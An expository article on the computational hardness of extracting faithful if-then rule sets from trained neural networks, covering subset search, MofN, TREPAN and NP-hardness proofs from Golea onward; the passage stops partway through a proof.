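# NP-hardness of extracting faithful rule sets from trained neural networks

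## What it means to extract a faithful rule set

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into if-then rules that people can read. A neural network passes numbers through many simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network may classify new cases well without its users knowing why. Everything it has learned is in the weights, and a typical network of the 1990s already had hundreds or thousands of them (Craven, 1996, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*).

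Since 1988, researchers have worked on translating trained neural networks into rules. In 1996, Mostefa Golea proved that doing this exactly can be NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no fast method works on every network if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. How much this result excludes depends on how closely the rules must match the network and on what "hard" means in such a theorem.

### Where the idea came from

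An expert system is a program that uses a store of if-then rules to reach conclusions, such as a diagnosis, and can show a user the rules behind each one. In 1988 Stephen Gallant described connectionist expert systems, which replaced the rules with a trained network. People no longer had to write rules by hand, but the system could no longer explain its conclusions by showing the rules behind them. Gallant therefore added a routine that extracted rules from a simple network to explain the system's inferences. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) treats this routine as the origin of the field.

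Researchers soon gave reasons other than Gallant's for wanting rules. Shavlik (1994), in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, wanted to make explicit any regularities of scientific interest that a network might have picked up. Another program, such as a planner, could also use what the network had learned. Towell and Shavlik argued in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that people can hardly trust a network that addresses a real problem if it cannot explain its decisions.

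Craven argues for extracting rules from a trained network rather than learning them directly from the data because, on some problems, networks predict better than the methods that produce readable models.

Decompositional methods extract rules from the weights of each unit and then combine them into a description of the whole network. Query-based methods, often called pedagogical in the literature, treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs on chosen inputs. The TREPAN algorithm, presented in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), builds a decision tree this way.

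### One unit and its rules

The simplest network is a single threshold unit: an artificial neuron that outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Take a unit with four inputs, B, C, D and E, each of them either true (1) or false (0). B, C and D have weight 2, E has weight −2, and the threshold is 3. The unit outputs 1, or "fires", exactly when

2B + 2C + 2D − 2E > 3.

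Four yes-or-no inputs allow 16 combinations, and the unit fires on five of them. On the other eleven the sum is 2 or less.

| B | C | D | E | Weighted sum | Rules below that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | all four |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | B, C, D |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | B, C, not E |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | B, D, not E |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | C, D, not E |

A *rule* is a statement of the form "if these input conditions all hold, the output is 1". Four rules describe this unit:

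- if B and C and D, the output is 1;
- if B and C and not E, the output is 1;
- if B and D and not E, the output is 1;
- if C and D and not E, the output is 1.

A *rule set* is several rules joined by "or", which logicians call a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). It outputs 1 when at least one rule applies and 0 otherwise.

The example comes from Towell and Shavlik (1993), *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. The unit in that paper has equal weights on B, C and D and the opposite weight on E; the numbers 2, −2 and 3 are one choice that fits. Their search first found five rules, but the fifth was redundant because a more general rule already covered every case in which it applied. The rule "If B and C and D and not E" is redundant in this way. It is correct, since the unit fires on that input, but it stays correct without "not E".

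A *prime rule* is a correct rule that becomes incorrect if any one of its conditions is dropped. The rule "B, C, not E" is correct because the sum is still 4 when the unmentioned input D takes its worst-case value, 0. If "not E" is dropped, the sum falls to 2 when D is false and E is true, so the unit does not activate and "B, C" is incorrect. Dropping B or C instead also gives a worst-case sum of 2, so the rule is prime. The same arithmetic shows that the other three rules are prime. Craven calls correct rules "valid" and prime rules "maximally general".

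A rule set is *faithful* if it gives the same answer as the network on every possible input. The rules can fail to apply to an input where the network outputs 1, or they can apply to an input where it outputs 0. Deleting "B, C, D" from the list causes the first kind of error, on the input where all four conditions are true. Shortening "B, C, not E" to "B, C" causes the second. Towell and Shavlik expected rules extracted from any reasonably complex network to make both kinds of error, unless they exactly copied each unit and its links.

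A faithful rule set always exists when the inputs take finitely many values. One can try every input and write a rule for each one that yields a 1, a procedure that Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler call full exploration in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks*. For the example unit, this gives five rules with four conditions each. These rules are faithful but longer than necessary, and on a larger network the result is typically as hard to understand as the network itself. The interesting problem is therefore to find a *smallest* rule set, a faithful one with the fewest rules.

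Four is the smallest possible number of rules here. In the last four rows of the table, the sum is 4 and each input satisfies exactly three of the four conditions B, C, D and not E. Each input fails a different condition, so a single rule that covered two of them could not depend on either of the conditions they fail. It would then also cover an input that fails both, where the sum is only 2. Each of the four inputs therefore needs its own rule.

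For a single threshold unit, the smallest rule set is the list of all its prime rules, because each weight has one sign and each input can push the output in only one direction. This need not hold for a network with hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Lehmann and colleagues give a function of three inputs, p, q and r, that has four prime rules: "p, r", "q, r", "q, not p" and "not p, not r". Only three are needed: "p, r", "not p, not r" and either of the other two. (They measure size by counting conditions, but counting rules gives the same result in this case.) After finding the prime rules, one must therefore still choose among them, which is itself a difficult problem when many rules overlap.

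Allowing a different kind of rule can make the description much shorter. An *M-of-N rule* applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik replaced their four rules with one M-of-N rule, which outputs 1 if at least 3 of {B, C, D, not E} hold. The size of a rule set therefore depends on the kind of rule allowed. Below, "rule set" means ordinary rules joined by "or" unless M-of-N rules are mentioned.

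Most trained networks use smooth units, whose output changes gradually between 0 and 1 instead of jumping. Methods that extract rules from the weights usually assume that each unit's output ends up close to 0 or 1, but Craven objects that hidden units often use the values in between. The definition of faithfulness doesn't depend on this assumption. A network that classifies always has a procedure for turning its final numbers into a decision, such as "yes if the output exceeds 0.5", and the rules have to match that decision.

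### Fidelity and accuracy

Published papers seldom establish faithfulness in this strict sense. They report *fidelity*, the share of inputs, usually test examples held back from training, on which the rules and the network agree. They also tend to report *accuracy*, the share of test examples on which the rules agree with the truth. In Zhou's notation f_R is the function that the rules compute, f_N the function that the network computes and h the correct answer. Over a test set X,

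fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)],

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)].

For years researchers tried to maximise both the rules' fidelity to the network and their accuracy. Zhou objected that these goals conflict whenever the network is wrong on a test example, because the rules cannot match both the network's output and the correct answer. Rules with perfect fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy.

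Suppose that E should act as a veto in the example unit, so that the correct output is 0 whenever E is true. The unit is then wrong on one of the 16 inputs, the one where B, C, D and E are all true. The four rules match the unit on every input, including that one, so their fidelity is 100 per cent and their accuracy is 15/16, or about 94 per cent. Deleting the rule "B, C, D" leaves a shorter set with 100 per cent accuracy but only 15/16 fidelity. The three remaining rules all contain "not E", so a reader would wrongly conclude that the unit treats E as a veto.

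Zhou argues that the way to evaluate extracted rules depends on their purpose. Fidelity should be ignored if the aim is an accurate and readable classifier and the network is only a means of getting one. If the aim is to understand how the network works, accuracy should be ignored instead, and rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they misdescribe it. Such rules are not rare. On two problems from molecular biology, the rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted had error rates on test examples equal to or lower than those of the original networks.

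The network's error rate limits the conflict between fidelity and accuracy. With two possible outputs, rules must agree with either the network or the truth, but not both, on each example the network gets wrong. If the network errs on 5 per cent of the test set, fidelity and accuracy can therefore add up to at most 195 per cent, and they conflict only on that 5 per cent. Rules with 80 per cent fidelity to this network disagree with it on 20 per cent of cases, and correcting its mistakes accounts for at most a quarter of those disagreements. The rest must have another cause, perhaps a decision to keep the rules short.

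The gap between measured fidelity and faithfulness is much wider. One of Towell and Shavlik's two problems was to recognise promoters, which are stretches of DNA, in strands 57 letters long. With four possible letters in each position, there are about 2 × 10³⁴ such strands. Rules could agree with the network on every strand anyone will ever test and still disagree with it on most of the others. For many purposes this does no harm, since nearly all of those strands will never turn up. But it matters a good deal for interpreting the theory. The hardness results that start with Golea's concern agreement on all inputs, so a high fidelity score on test data doesn't contradict them or show that an extraction method has overcome them.

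### What "hard" means

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the number of computing steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here is the length of the written description of a network or formula. An algorithm counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size.

The class **P** contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast algorithm can answer. One example is whether a given rule set outputs 1 on a given input, which takes one pass through the rules. Another is whether a given rule is correct for a single threshold unit, which can be checked, as with "B, C, not E" above, by setting each unmentioned input to its worst value and adding up the weights.

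**NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is "Is there an input that makes this logical formula true?" The evidence is the input itself, which may take a long search to find but is quick to check. Every problem in P is also in NP, and most researchers believe that NP contains more, though nobody has proved it.

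A problem is **NP-hard** if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Deciding whether a Boolean formula has a satisfying input is NP-hard, so an algorithm that did this quickly and correctly for every formula would prove that P = NP. NP-hardness therefore rules out a fast general algorithm only if P and NP differ.

**coNP** is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have evidence that can be checked quickly. "Is this formula false on every input?" is in coNP because one input that makes the formula true proves the answer is "no". "Do these rules agree with this network on every input?" is in coNP too, because one input on which they disagree proves the answer is "no". A "yes" to either question is a claim about all inputs, and no one knows how to give a short proof of it in every case. The hardest problems in coNP are called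 coNP-complete, and the formula question is one of them.

In searching for a small faithful rule set, we ask whether there is a set of at most k rules that agrees with the network on every input. Checking even one candidate set is a coNP question, and the search adds the question of whether any candidate passes. Problems of this form make up the **second level of the polynomial hierarchy**, and theorists believe that the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP.

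All of these classes describe the worst case as problems grow. A table of 16 rows fully describes the four-input unit, but with 100 yes-or-no inputs the table would have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, too many to fill in. An NP-hardness proof shows that no single algorithm is fast on all networks of the given kind, unless P = NP. The proof usually relies on networks constructed for the purpose. Other networks with 100 inputs can still be easy, and those that training produces might be among them. NP-hardness also does not by itself imply exponential running time, because a running time can grow faster than every polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

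## The exponential cost of reading rules from weights, 1988 to 1996

Researchers ran into exponential running times in rule extraction years before anyone proved a hardness theorem about it. In 1988 Saito and Nakano trained a network for medical diagnosis and searched for the input combinations that produced each output. In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991), Fu described a search called KT for networks with one or more layers and tested it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. Towell and Shavlik called such methods "subset" algorithms because they look for sets of incoming links strong enough to make a unit fire. They also wrote their own subset algorithm as a baseline for their new method.

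### Trying every subset of links

The sign of an input's weight determines whether the input must be true or false to help the unit reach its threshold. In the example unit, B, C and D have weight 2, E has weight −2 and the threshold is 3, so the useful conditions are B, C, D and "not E". A condition such as "not B" can only lower the sum, so no prime rule contains it.

The search picks a subset of the four useful conditions, gives every other input its worst value and compares the weighted sum with 3. If the subset is empty, the worst-case sum is −2 (B, C and D off, E on). Each condition added to the subset raises that sum by 2.

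| Conditions in the subset | Number of subsets | Worst-case sum | Correct rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The search then deletes the redundant rule with four conditions and keeps the four prime rules.

The table covers 16 subsets (2⁴) because each of the four conditions is either in or out. A unit with n links has 2ⁿ subsets, so each extra link doubles the work. Twenty links give about a million subsets, and thirty give about a billion. Towell and Shavlik's network for recognising promoters had 228 input units, four for each of 57 positions in the DNA. A unit linked to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ subsets.

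Saito and Nakano had to search an even larger space, because they wrote rules directly from the network's inputs to its outputs. An input can push an output up through one hidden unit and down through another, so the sign of a single weight no longer determines whether to try the input as true or as false. Each input can then appear in a rule as true, appear as false or not appear at all, which, as Craven points out, makes 3ⁿ possible rules for n inputs. For 20 inputs, that is about 3.5 billion.

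Within a single unit, the search can use the sizes of the weights as well as their signs to skip subsets of links. If the heaviest link alone cannot make the unit fire, no other single link can, so the search can skip them all. Craven reports a 1994 result by Sethi and Yoo that, even with this saving, the number of subsets visited grows exponentially with the number of links n, in proportion to 2ⁿ√(2/πn). For 20 links, this is about 187,000 subsets instead of 1,048,576.

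### What the caps give up

Every working version of subset search therefore stopped early. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions in a rule. For 20 inputs, this cuts the number of candidates from 3.5 billion to 87,441. With any fixed limit, the number of candidates grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Even with this limit, they extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

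A search that caps rule length misses every prime rule longer than the cap. With a cap of two conditions, it would find no rules for the example unit, and an empty rule set outputs 0 on every input, which is wrong for the five inputs where the unit fires. Choosing a safe cap requires knowing how long the rules are. Towell and Shavlik estimated that, for one of their DNA problems, even the smallest safe cap could require examining more than 100,000 sets.

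The cap in Saito and Nakano's procedure could also let in incorrect rules, because they did not test candidates against the worst case. They switched on the inputs the rule required to be true, left all others off and checked that the network gave the right output. Then they switched on the inputs the rule required to be false and checked that the output changed. Suppose the correct rule is "x₁, not x₂, not x₃, not x₄" and the cap allows only two negated conditions. The shorter rule "x₁, not x₂, not x₃" passes both checks, yet it also applies when x₄ is on, where the network may answer differently.

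Towell and Shavlik capped the number of rules instead of their length. For each unit, their program first collects sets of positively weighted links whose weights sum to more than the threshold. For each set, it looks for negatively weighted links that could bring the sum back below the threshold, and writes a rule that excludes them. On the example unit, the first step gives {B, C}, {B, D}, {C, D} and {B, C, D}. E can bring the sum for any of the pairs below the threshold, but not the sum for the triple, so the program produces the same four rules as before. If the cap allowed only three positive sets, one rule would be missing and the rule set would no longer be faithful.

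### A slow search and a long answer

A search for rules can be slow even when the answer is short. A unit that fires only when all of its 20 inputs are on has one prime rule, but a search that goes from small subsets of inputs to large ones examines 1,048,575 subsets before reaching it.

For a single unit, a better search avoids this waste. It considers the useful conditions from the heaviest weight to the lightest, adding some and skipping others, and stops as soon as the rule is correct. The resulting rule is prime because it was incorrect before the last condition was added, and dropping any earlier, heavier condition would lower the sum at least as much. The search abandons a partial rule only when adding all the lighter conditions would still not make it correct. Every surviving partial rule therefore leads to at least one prime rule, so the running time depends on the number of prime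 rules, apart from a factor polynomial in n, rather than on the number of subsets.

But the number of prime rules can be exponential. For example, a unit might have n equally weighted inputs, with n even, and fire when at least half of them are on. Any n/2 of the inputs then form a prime rule, since n/2 are enough to make the unit fire and n/2 − 1 are not. The number of such rules is the binomial coefficient C(n, n/2).

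A faithful rule set needs all of these rules, for the same reason the example unit needed all four of its rules. A rule that covered two different cases with exactly n/2 inputs on would also cover the case where only their shared inputs are on, and the unit does not fire in that case.

For 10 inputs this makes 252 rules, and for 20 inputs 184,756. For 100 inputs it makes about 10²⁹, which would take a computer about three trillion years to list at a billion rules a second, although the unit itself can be described in one line. This cost doesn't depend on whether P = NP, because even an algorithm that found every rule immediately would have to write them all down. No threshold unit with the same number of inputs has more prime rules. The conditions of one prime rule never include all the conditions of another, and by Sperner's theorem a collection of subsets with that property has at most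 C(n, n/2) members when n is even.

Checking a rule against a single unit takes only about n additions, but checking it through hidden layers is more complicated. Craven describes a method of Gallant's that passes ranges of possible values from layer to layer. It fixes the inputs that the rule mentions, lets the others take any value, and computes the range of possible outputs for each unit. If the final range lies entirely on the "yes" side, the rule is correct. The method never accepts an incorrect rule, but it can reject correct ones because it treats the hidden units as independent. Suppose one hidden unit fires when x is on, another fires when x is off, and the output fires when either does. Exactly one hidden unit is on at any time, so the output is always 1. But the ranges allow both hidden units to be off at once, so the method cannot confirm this without fixing x. A later refinement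 used linear programming to narrow the ranges, but Craven notes that it still assumed independence within a layer.

### M-of-N rules and the MofN algorithm

Allowing M-of-N rules greatly reduces the length problem. The unit with 20 equal inputs needs one such rule, "at least 10 of 20", instead of 184,756 ordinary rules, and the example unit needs one instead of four. One of the MONK's problems, a set of artificial tests for learning programs, is to decide whether exactly two of six attributes have a given value. This takes 15 ordinary rules of six conditions each, but can be written with M-of-N rules as "at least 2 of the six and not at least 3 of the six". M-of-N rules can still express everything ordinary rules can, because M = N gives an "and" and M = 1 gives an "or".

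The saving depends on the weights being equal or nearly so. Training rarely makes them exactly equal, and Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, MofN, imposes the equality itself:

1. Group the links into each unit by weight, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that cannot change whether the unit fires, and groups that never make a difference on a training example.
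4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the thresholds, to repair some of the damage done by the earlier steps.
5. Write one rule for each unit, comparing a weighted count of true conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, turn the weighted count into plain M-of-N rules.

Their illustration has a unit with seven links, four of weight about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. The light links contribute at most 4.4 in total. For any threshold between 10.5 and 12.2, two heavy links are enough to activate the unit, but one heavy link plus all the light ones is not. The light links therefore never affect the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

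A unit with weights of 5.1 on four inputs, 3.5 on three others and a threshold of 10 fires if two of the first group are on, or one of the first and two of the second, or all three of the second. Step 6 can express this as three readable rules. It does not always succeed, and when a unit would need more than five rules, the algorithm leaves the weighted sum in place.

Towell and Shavlik estimate that their algorithm's running time grows roughly as the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas subset search takes exponential time. They can only estimate this because step 4 uses backpropagation, the standard training procedure, whose running time nobody can state exactly in advance. The algorithm also sacrifices some faithfulness for speed. Step 5 restates a network exactly, but the first four steps have already changed its weights and thresholds and removed some of its links. The algorithm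 does not bound how many inputs the altered network classifies differently from the original.

The effect of the alteration depends on how well the weights already cluster. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from an existing set of rules before training them. Links that stood for a condition in a rule started with large weights and the rest with small ones, and training left the weights in loose groups. They named the method's dependence on this clustering as a limitation. Craven and Shavlik later extended the method to ordinary networks by changing the training procedure to push weights together.

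### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested both algorithms on two problems from molecular biology. For promoters, they had 53 positive and 53 negative examples. For splice junctions, they drew 1,000 examples at random from a collection of 3,190. Splice junctions are the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein. Each network began from rules in the biological literature. These rules performed poorly, and the promoter rules did not recognise a single promoter. Towell and Shavlik then trained the networks and extracted rules in ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, which means training on nine tenths of the examples, testing on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until each tenth has been used for testing.

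| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from capped subset search | 322 | 364 |
| Conditions in those rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |
| Fidelity of capped subset search | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity of MofN | 99% | 93% |

A set of more than 300 rules gave a different answer from the network on about one example in eight, and Towell and Shavlik note that closer agreement would have required many more rules. MofN extracted nine rules from a network with about 3,000 links that had been trained on all 106 promoter examples, but five of the rules still contained weighted sums.

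The fidelity figures were measured on the training examples, which favours both methods, since MofN uses those examples to decide what to remove. Fidelity was also lower on the examples that the network got wrong, where the MofN rules agreed with it only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for splice junctions. The rules therefore explain little about why the network makes mistakes.

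### Matching weights to templates

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, objected to the weighted sums and looked for the M-of-N rule closest to each unit. They first counted the candidates. For a unit with k inputs, one chooses which N inputs to list, whether each appears plain or negated, and a value of M from 1 to N. The total is

Σ N · 2ᴺ · C(k, N) = 2k · 3ᵏ⁻¹, summing over N from 1 to k,

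which is 393,660 for 10 inputs and over 46 billion for 20.

They avoided almost all of this search by representing each candidate as a template, an idealised set of weights. In the template for an M-of-N rule, the N listed inputs have weights of equal size p, positive or negative, and all other weights are zero. M and N determine the threshold. For a given N, the template closest to the actual unit must use the N inputs with the largest weights in absolute value, with their actual signs, so each pair of M and N needs at most one template. The sign of the unit's threshold term rules out about half of the pairs. With inputs coded as −1 and +1, only 30 templates remain for 10 inputs and 110 for 20. A short formula gives the best p for each template, and the algorithm picks the template closest to the real weights.

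This finds the nearest rule quickly, but it measures distance between weights, so a template can be close to a unit and still fire on different inputs. On the MONK's problems, the rules did exactly as well as the networks. On US Congress voting data, the rules reached 95.9 per cent accuracy on test examples and the network 95.7. On promoters, Alexander and Mozer obtained a single rule that required at least five of 13 letters at particular positions. It was right on 87.6 per cent of test examples and the network on 94.2, so the two must have disagreed on at least 6.6 per cent.

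### Learning rules from the network's answers

The weight-based methods all assume that hidden units are close to fully on or fully off. Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, did not use the weights and instead treated extraction as a problem of learning the network's behaviour, with the network labelling as many new examples as needed. Their algorithms learned both ordinary and M-of-N rules more efficiently than conventional search.

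TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published next and Craven developed further in 1996, produces a decision tree: a sequence of tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to a final class. The network first labels its own training examples. TREPAN then grows the tree from the top, always expanding the node with the largest value of

(share of examples that reach the node) × (1 − fidelity at the node),

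that is, the node where a further test could remove the most disagreement. The tests are M-of-N conditions. Each starts as the best single condition, and the program adds further conditions one by one, keeping M the same or raising it by one, as long as the test separates the classes better.

Ordinary tree-learning programs have few examples left by the time they reach the lower branches. TREPAN generates more, and in the 1995 experiments it had at least 1,000 for every test. It draws random examples in which feature values occur about as often as in the training data, so the tree is most faithful to the network on likely inputs. Each generated example must also pass all the tests above the node it is generated for. Craven did not let a feature appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because finding an example that meets several overlapping tests can amount to solving a satisfiability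 problem, which is NP-hard in general.

In the 1995 experiments, the trees had at most 15 tests. The last column below gives the accuracy of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data.

| Problem | Fidelity of TREPAN | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of TREPAN | Accuracy of C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
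| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The 85.7 per cent does not show that TREPAN was worse than MofN, because these fidelity figures come from test examples and the promoter data were larger and more complex than Towell and Shavlik's. TREPAN's trees were also small. On the protein-coding problem they used 10 tests on average, compared with 155 for C4.5. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it works on classifiers with any internal structure.

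TREPAN does not guarantee that its tree matches the network on all inputs. It stops dividing a branch once it is 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the examples reaching it belong to one class, and the size limit can stop it sooner. Both percentages refer to examples drawn from TREPAN's model of the data, so a tree can meet the standard on every branch and still be wrong on inputs that model treats as unlikely. Suppose a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs outputs 1 on exactly one of its 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. One rule with 100 conditions describes the network faithfully, but 1,000 uniformly random queries would have less than one chance in 10²⁷ of including that input.

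## Golea's 1996 hardness result and the proofs that sharpened it

In 1996 Mostefa Golea presented *On the Complexity of Rule Extraction from Neural Networks and Network Querying* at a workshop in Brighton. According to Zhou, who calls the result a salient theoretical discovery, it showed that in many cases extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard, and so is extracting them directly from the data. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) cites Golea for the weaker statement that extraction can be NP-hard, and adds that it is unclear how the shortcuts in existing algorithms affect the time and memory they actually need.

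The central claim about networks has a short proof. The version below uses standard facts about logical formulas and does not follow Golea's text.

### Turning a formula into a network

The proof starts from 3-SAT, a restricted form of the satisfiability problem that is still NP-hard. A 3-SAT formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three conditions with "or", as in "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". The problem is to decide whether some input makes every clause true.

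A single threshold unit can compute a clause by giving each plain variable weight 1 and each negated variable weight −1. The weighted sum is lowest when every condition in the clause fails, and each condition that holds raises it by 1.

| Clause | Weighted sum | Sum when the clause is false | The unit fires when the sum is |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 0 | at least 1 |
| x₁ or not x₂ or x₃ | x₁ − x₂ + x₃ | −1 | at least 0 |
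| x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | x₁ − x₂ − x₃ | −2 | at least −1 |
| not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃ | −x₁ − x₂ − x₃ | −3 | at least −2 |

(The sums are whole numbers, so "at least 0" means the same as "exceeds −½".)

Each of the formula's m clauses gets one such unit, and every clause unit connects with weight 1 to an output unit with threshold m − ½. The output unit fires only when all m clause units fire, so the network outputs 1 on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The network has one hidden layer, and constructing it takes time roughly proportional to the formula's length.

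Suppose a fast algorithm could extract the smallest faithful rule set from any network. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network outputs 0 on every input. The empty rule set does too, so it is the smallest faithful rule set. If the formula is satisfiable, the network outputs 1 on some input, where the empty rule set is wrong, so the smallest faithful rule set has at least one rule. Checking whether the algorithm returned any rules would therefore decide 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, so extracting the smallest faithful rule set is NP-hard too.

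With three variables, each clause on x₁, x₂ and x₃ excludes one of the eight inputs. For example, "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" excludes the input where only x₂ is on. Three different clauses leave five inputs on which the network outputs 1, while all eight clauses leave none, so the smallest rule set is empty. In a formula with hundreds of variables, each clause excludes an eighth of all inputs, but these exclusions overlap, and nobody knows a fast general way to tell whether any inputs remain.

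### What the proof does not need

The proof hardly depends on the rule set being the smallest. An ordinary rule applies to at least one input unless it contradicts itself, for example by requiring both x₁ and not x₁. Once an extractor has removed such contradictory rules, any faithful rule set for a network that always outputs 0 is empty. Finding a faithful rule set of any length is therefore NP-hard.

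Extraction remains hard even if the extractor may take more time when there are more rules to write, with a running time polynomial in the combined size of the network and the rule set. On an unsatisfiable formula the rule set is empty, so the extractor would have to stop within a time limit that can be computed in advance. If it was still running at that limit, the formula would have to be satisfiable, so the extractor could be used to decide 3-SAT in polynomial time. For a single threshold unit, the search from heaviest to lightest weight does meet this more lenient standard, but for networks with even one hidden layer, no extractor can meet it unless P = NP.

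Changing the form of the rules does not avoid the hardness either. The shortest M-of-N description of a network that always outputs 0 is also empty, and the smallest decision tree for it is a single leaf labelled 0.

Finding a rule set that is only somewhat longer than necessary is also hard, as a small addition to the network shows. The new network has an extra input z and twenty extra inputs y₁ to y₂₀, and it outputs 1 if z is on, or if the formula is true and at least ten of the y inputs are on. It still needs only one hidden layer, which contains the m clause units, a unit that counts the y inputs and a unit that copies z. The output unit gives weight m + 1 to the copy of z and weight 1 to each of the others, and its threshold is m + ½.

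If the formula is unsatisfiable, the single rule "if z, the output is 1" is faithful. If some input satisfies the formula, then with the x inputs fixed at those values and z off, the rules have to describe "at least 10 of 20", which takes 184,756 ordinary rules. An extractor that guaranteed at most 100,000 times the minimum number of rules would therefore distinguish the two cases. Adding y inputs widens the gap exponentially, so unless P = NP, no fast extractor can guarantee a rule set within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

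### Networks that are already rule sets

The hard part of extracting rules from the clause network is determining whether its output is ever 1. For some other networks this is easy to determine, but finding a brief description of the network is still hard.

Any rule set can be written as a network with one hidden layer. Each rule becomes a hidden unit that fires when all the rule's conditions hold. For the rule "B, C, not E", the unit fires when B + C − E exceeds 1.5, which happens only when B and C are on and E is off. The output unit has weight 1 on every hidden unit and threshold 0.5, so it fires when at least one rule applies.

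Each hidden unit in such a network is a rule, so a faithful rule set is easy to extract. The remaining problem is to shorten the list, which logic circuit designers call DNF minimisation. Lehmann and colleagues' function with four prime rules is a small example. Its network has four hidden units, but three rules are enough. In a larger network, hundreds of overlapping rules may together cover every possible input, in which case the smallest rule set is a single rule with no conditions. Recognising such a case means deciding whether every input satisfies at least one rule, which is coNP-complete.

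In *The Minimum Equivalent DNF Problem and Shortest Implicants* (1998), Christopher Umans proved that deciding whether a given rule set has an equivalent of size at most k is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where size is the number of conditions rather than rules. Every rule set is also a one-hidden-layer network, so finding the shortest faithful description of such a network is at least this hard. It is no harder if k is at most polynomial in the size of the network.

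This is a stronger statement than NP-hardness. A program that could consult a perfect satisfiability solver, getting each answer in a single step, could immediately decide whether a clause network ever outputs 1 and could test any proposed rule set against the network. But it would still have a vast number of proposals to test, and researchers know of no way to cut the search down to a polynomial number of consultations. In a 1999 paper on the hardness of approximation, Umans showed that the problem stays at this level even if the rule set only has to be within a factor of n^ε of the shortest, for some fixed ε above 0, where n is the size of the given rule set.

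Choosing the smallest set of rules is hard even when a network has few enough inputs to try them all and list its answers in a table. The network's compactness compared with that table is therefore not the only source of difficulty. William Masek proved in 1979 that finding the smallest DNF is NP-hard even given the complete table, where an algorithm counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in the 2^d rows for d inputs. Vitaly Feldman strengthened this in *Hardness of Approximate Two-Level Logic Minimization and PAC Learning with Membership Queries* (2006), proving that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of d^γ of the smallest number of rules, for some constant γ above 0.

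When the full truth table is available, a greedy algorithm gives a reasonable approximation. It lists all the prime rules, of which there are at most 3^d, and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered. The result has at most about 1 + 0.69d times the minimum number of rules, which is a factor of about 15 for d = 20. An algorithm that has only the network and must run in time polynomial in the network's size cannot guarantee even a factor of 100,000.

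### Checking rules that someone has already extracted

Most of the extraction algorithms of the 1990s gave no guarantee of faithfulness, so it would be useful to check their output. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, showed that deciding whether given rules hold for a network of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, is coNP-complete. The result covers rules whose conditions are ranges of single inputs, rules whose conditions are linear inequalities over several inputs, and M-of-N rules.

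The proof again starts from 3-SAT, but the inputs can now take any real value, so the construction has to cope with inputs that are neither true nor false. Wurm uses a function f that ReLU units can compute: it leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower values to 0 and cuts higher ones to 1. For each input xᵢ between 0 and 1, the network computes

vᵢ = f(2xᵢ − 1) and v̄ᵢ = f(1 − 2xᵢ),

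which stand for "xᵢ" and "not xᵢ". At most one of the two is above 0, and at xᵢ = ½ both are 0. Each clause unit applies f to the sum of its three conditions. With q clauses, the output is the sum of the clause values minus (q − 1), or 0 if that is negative.

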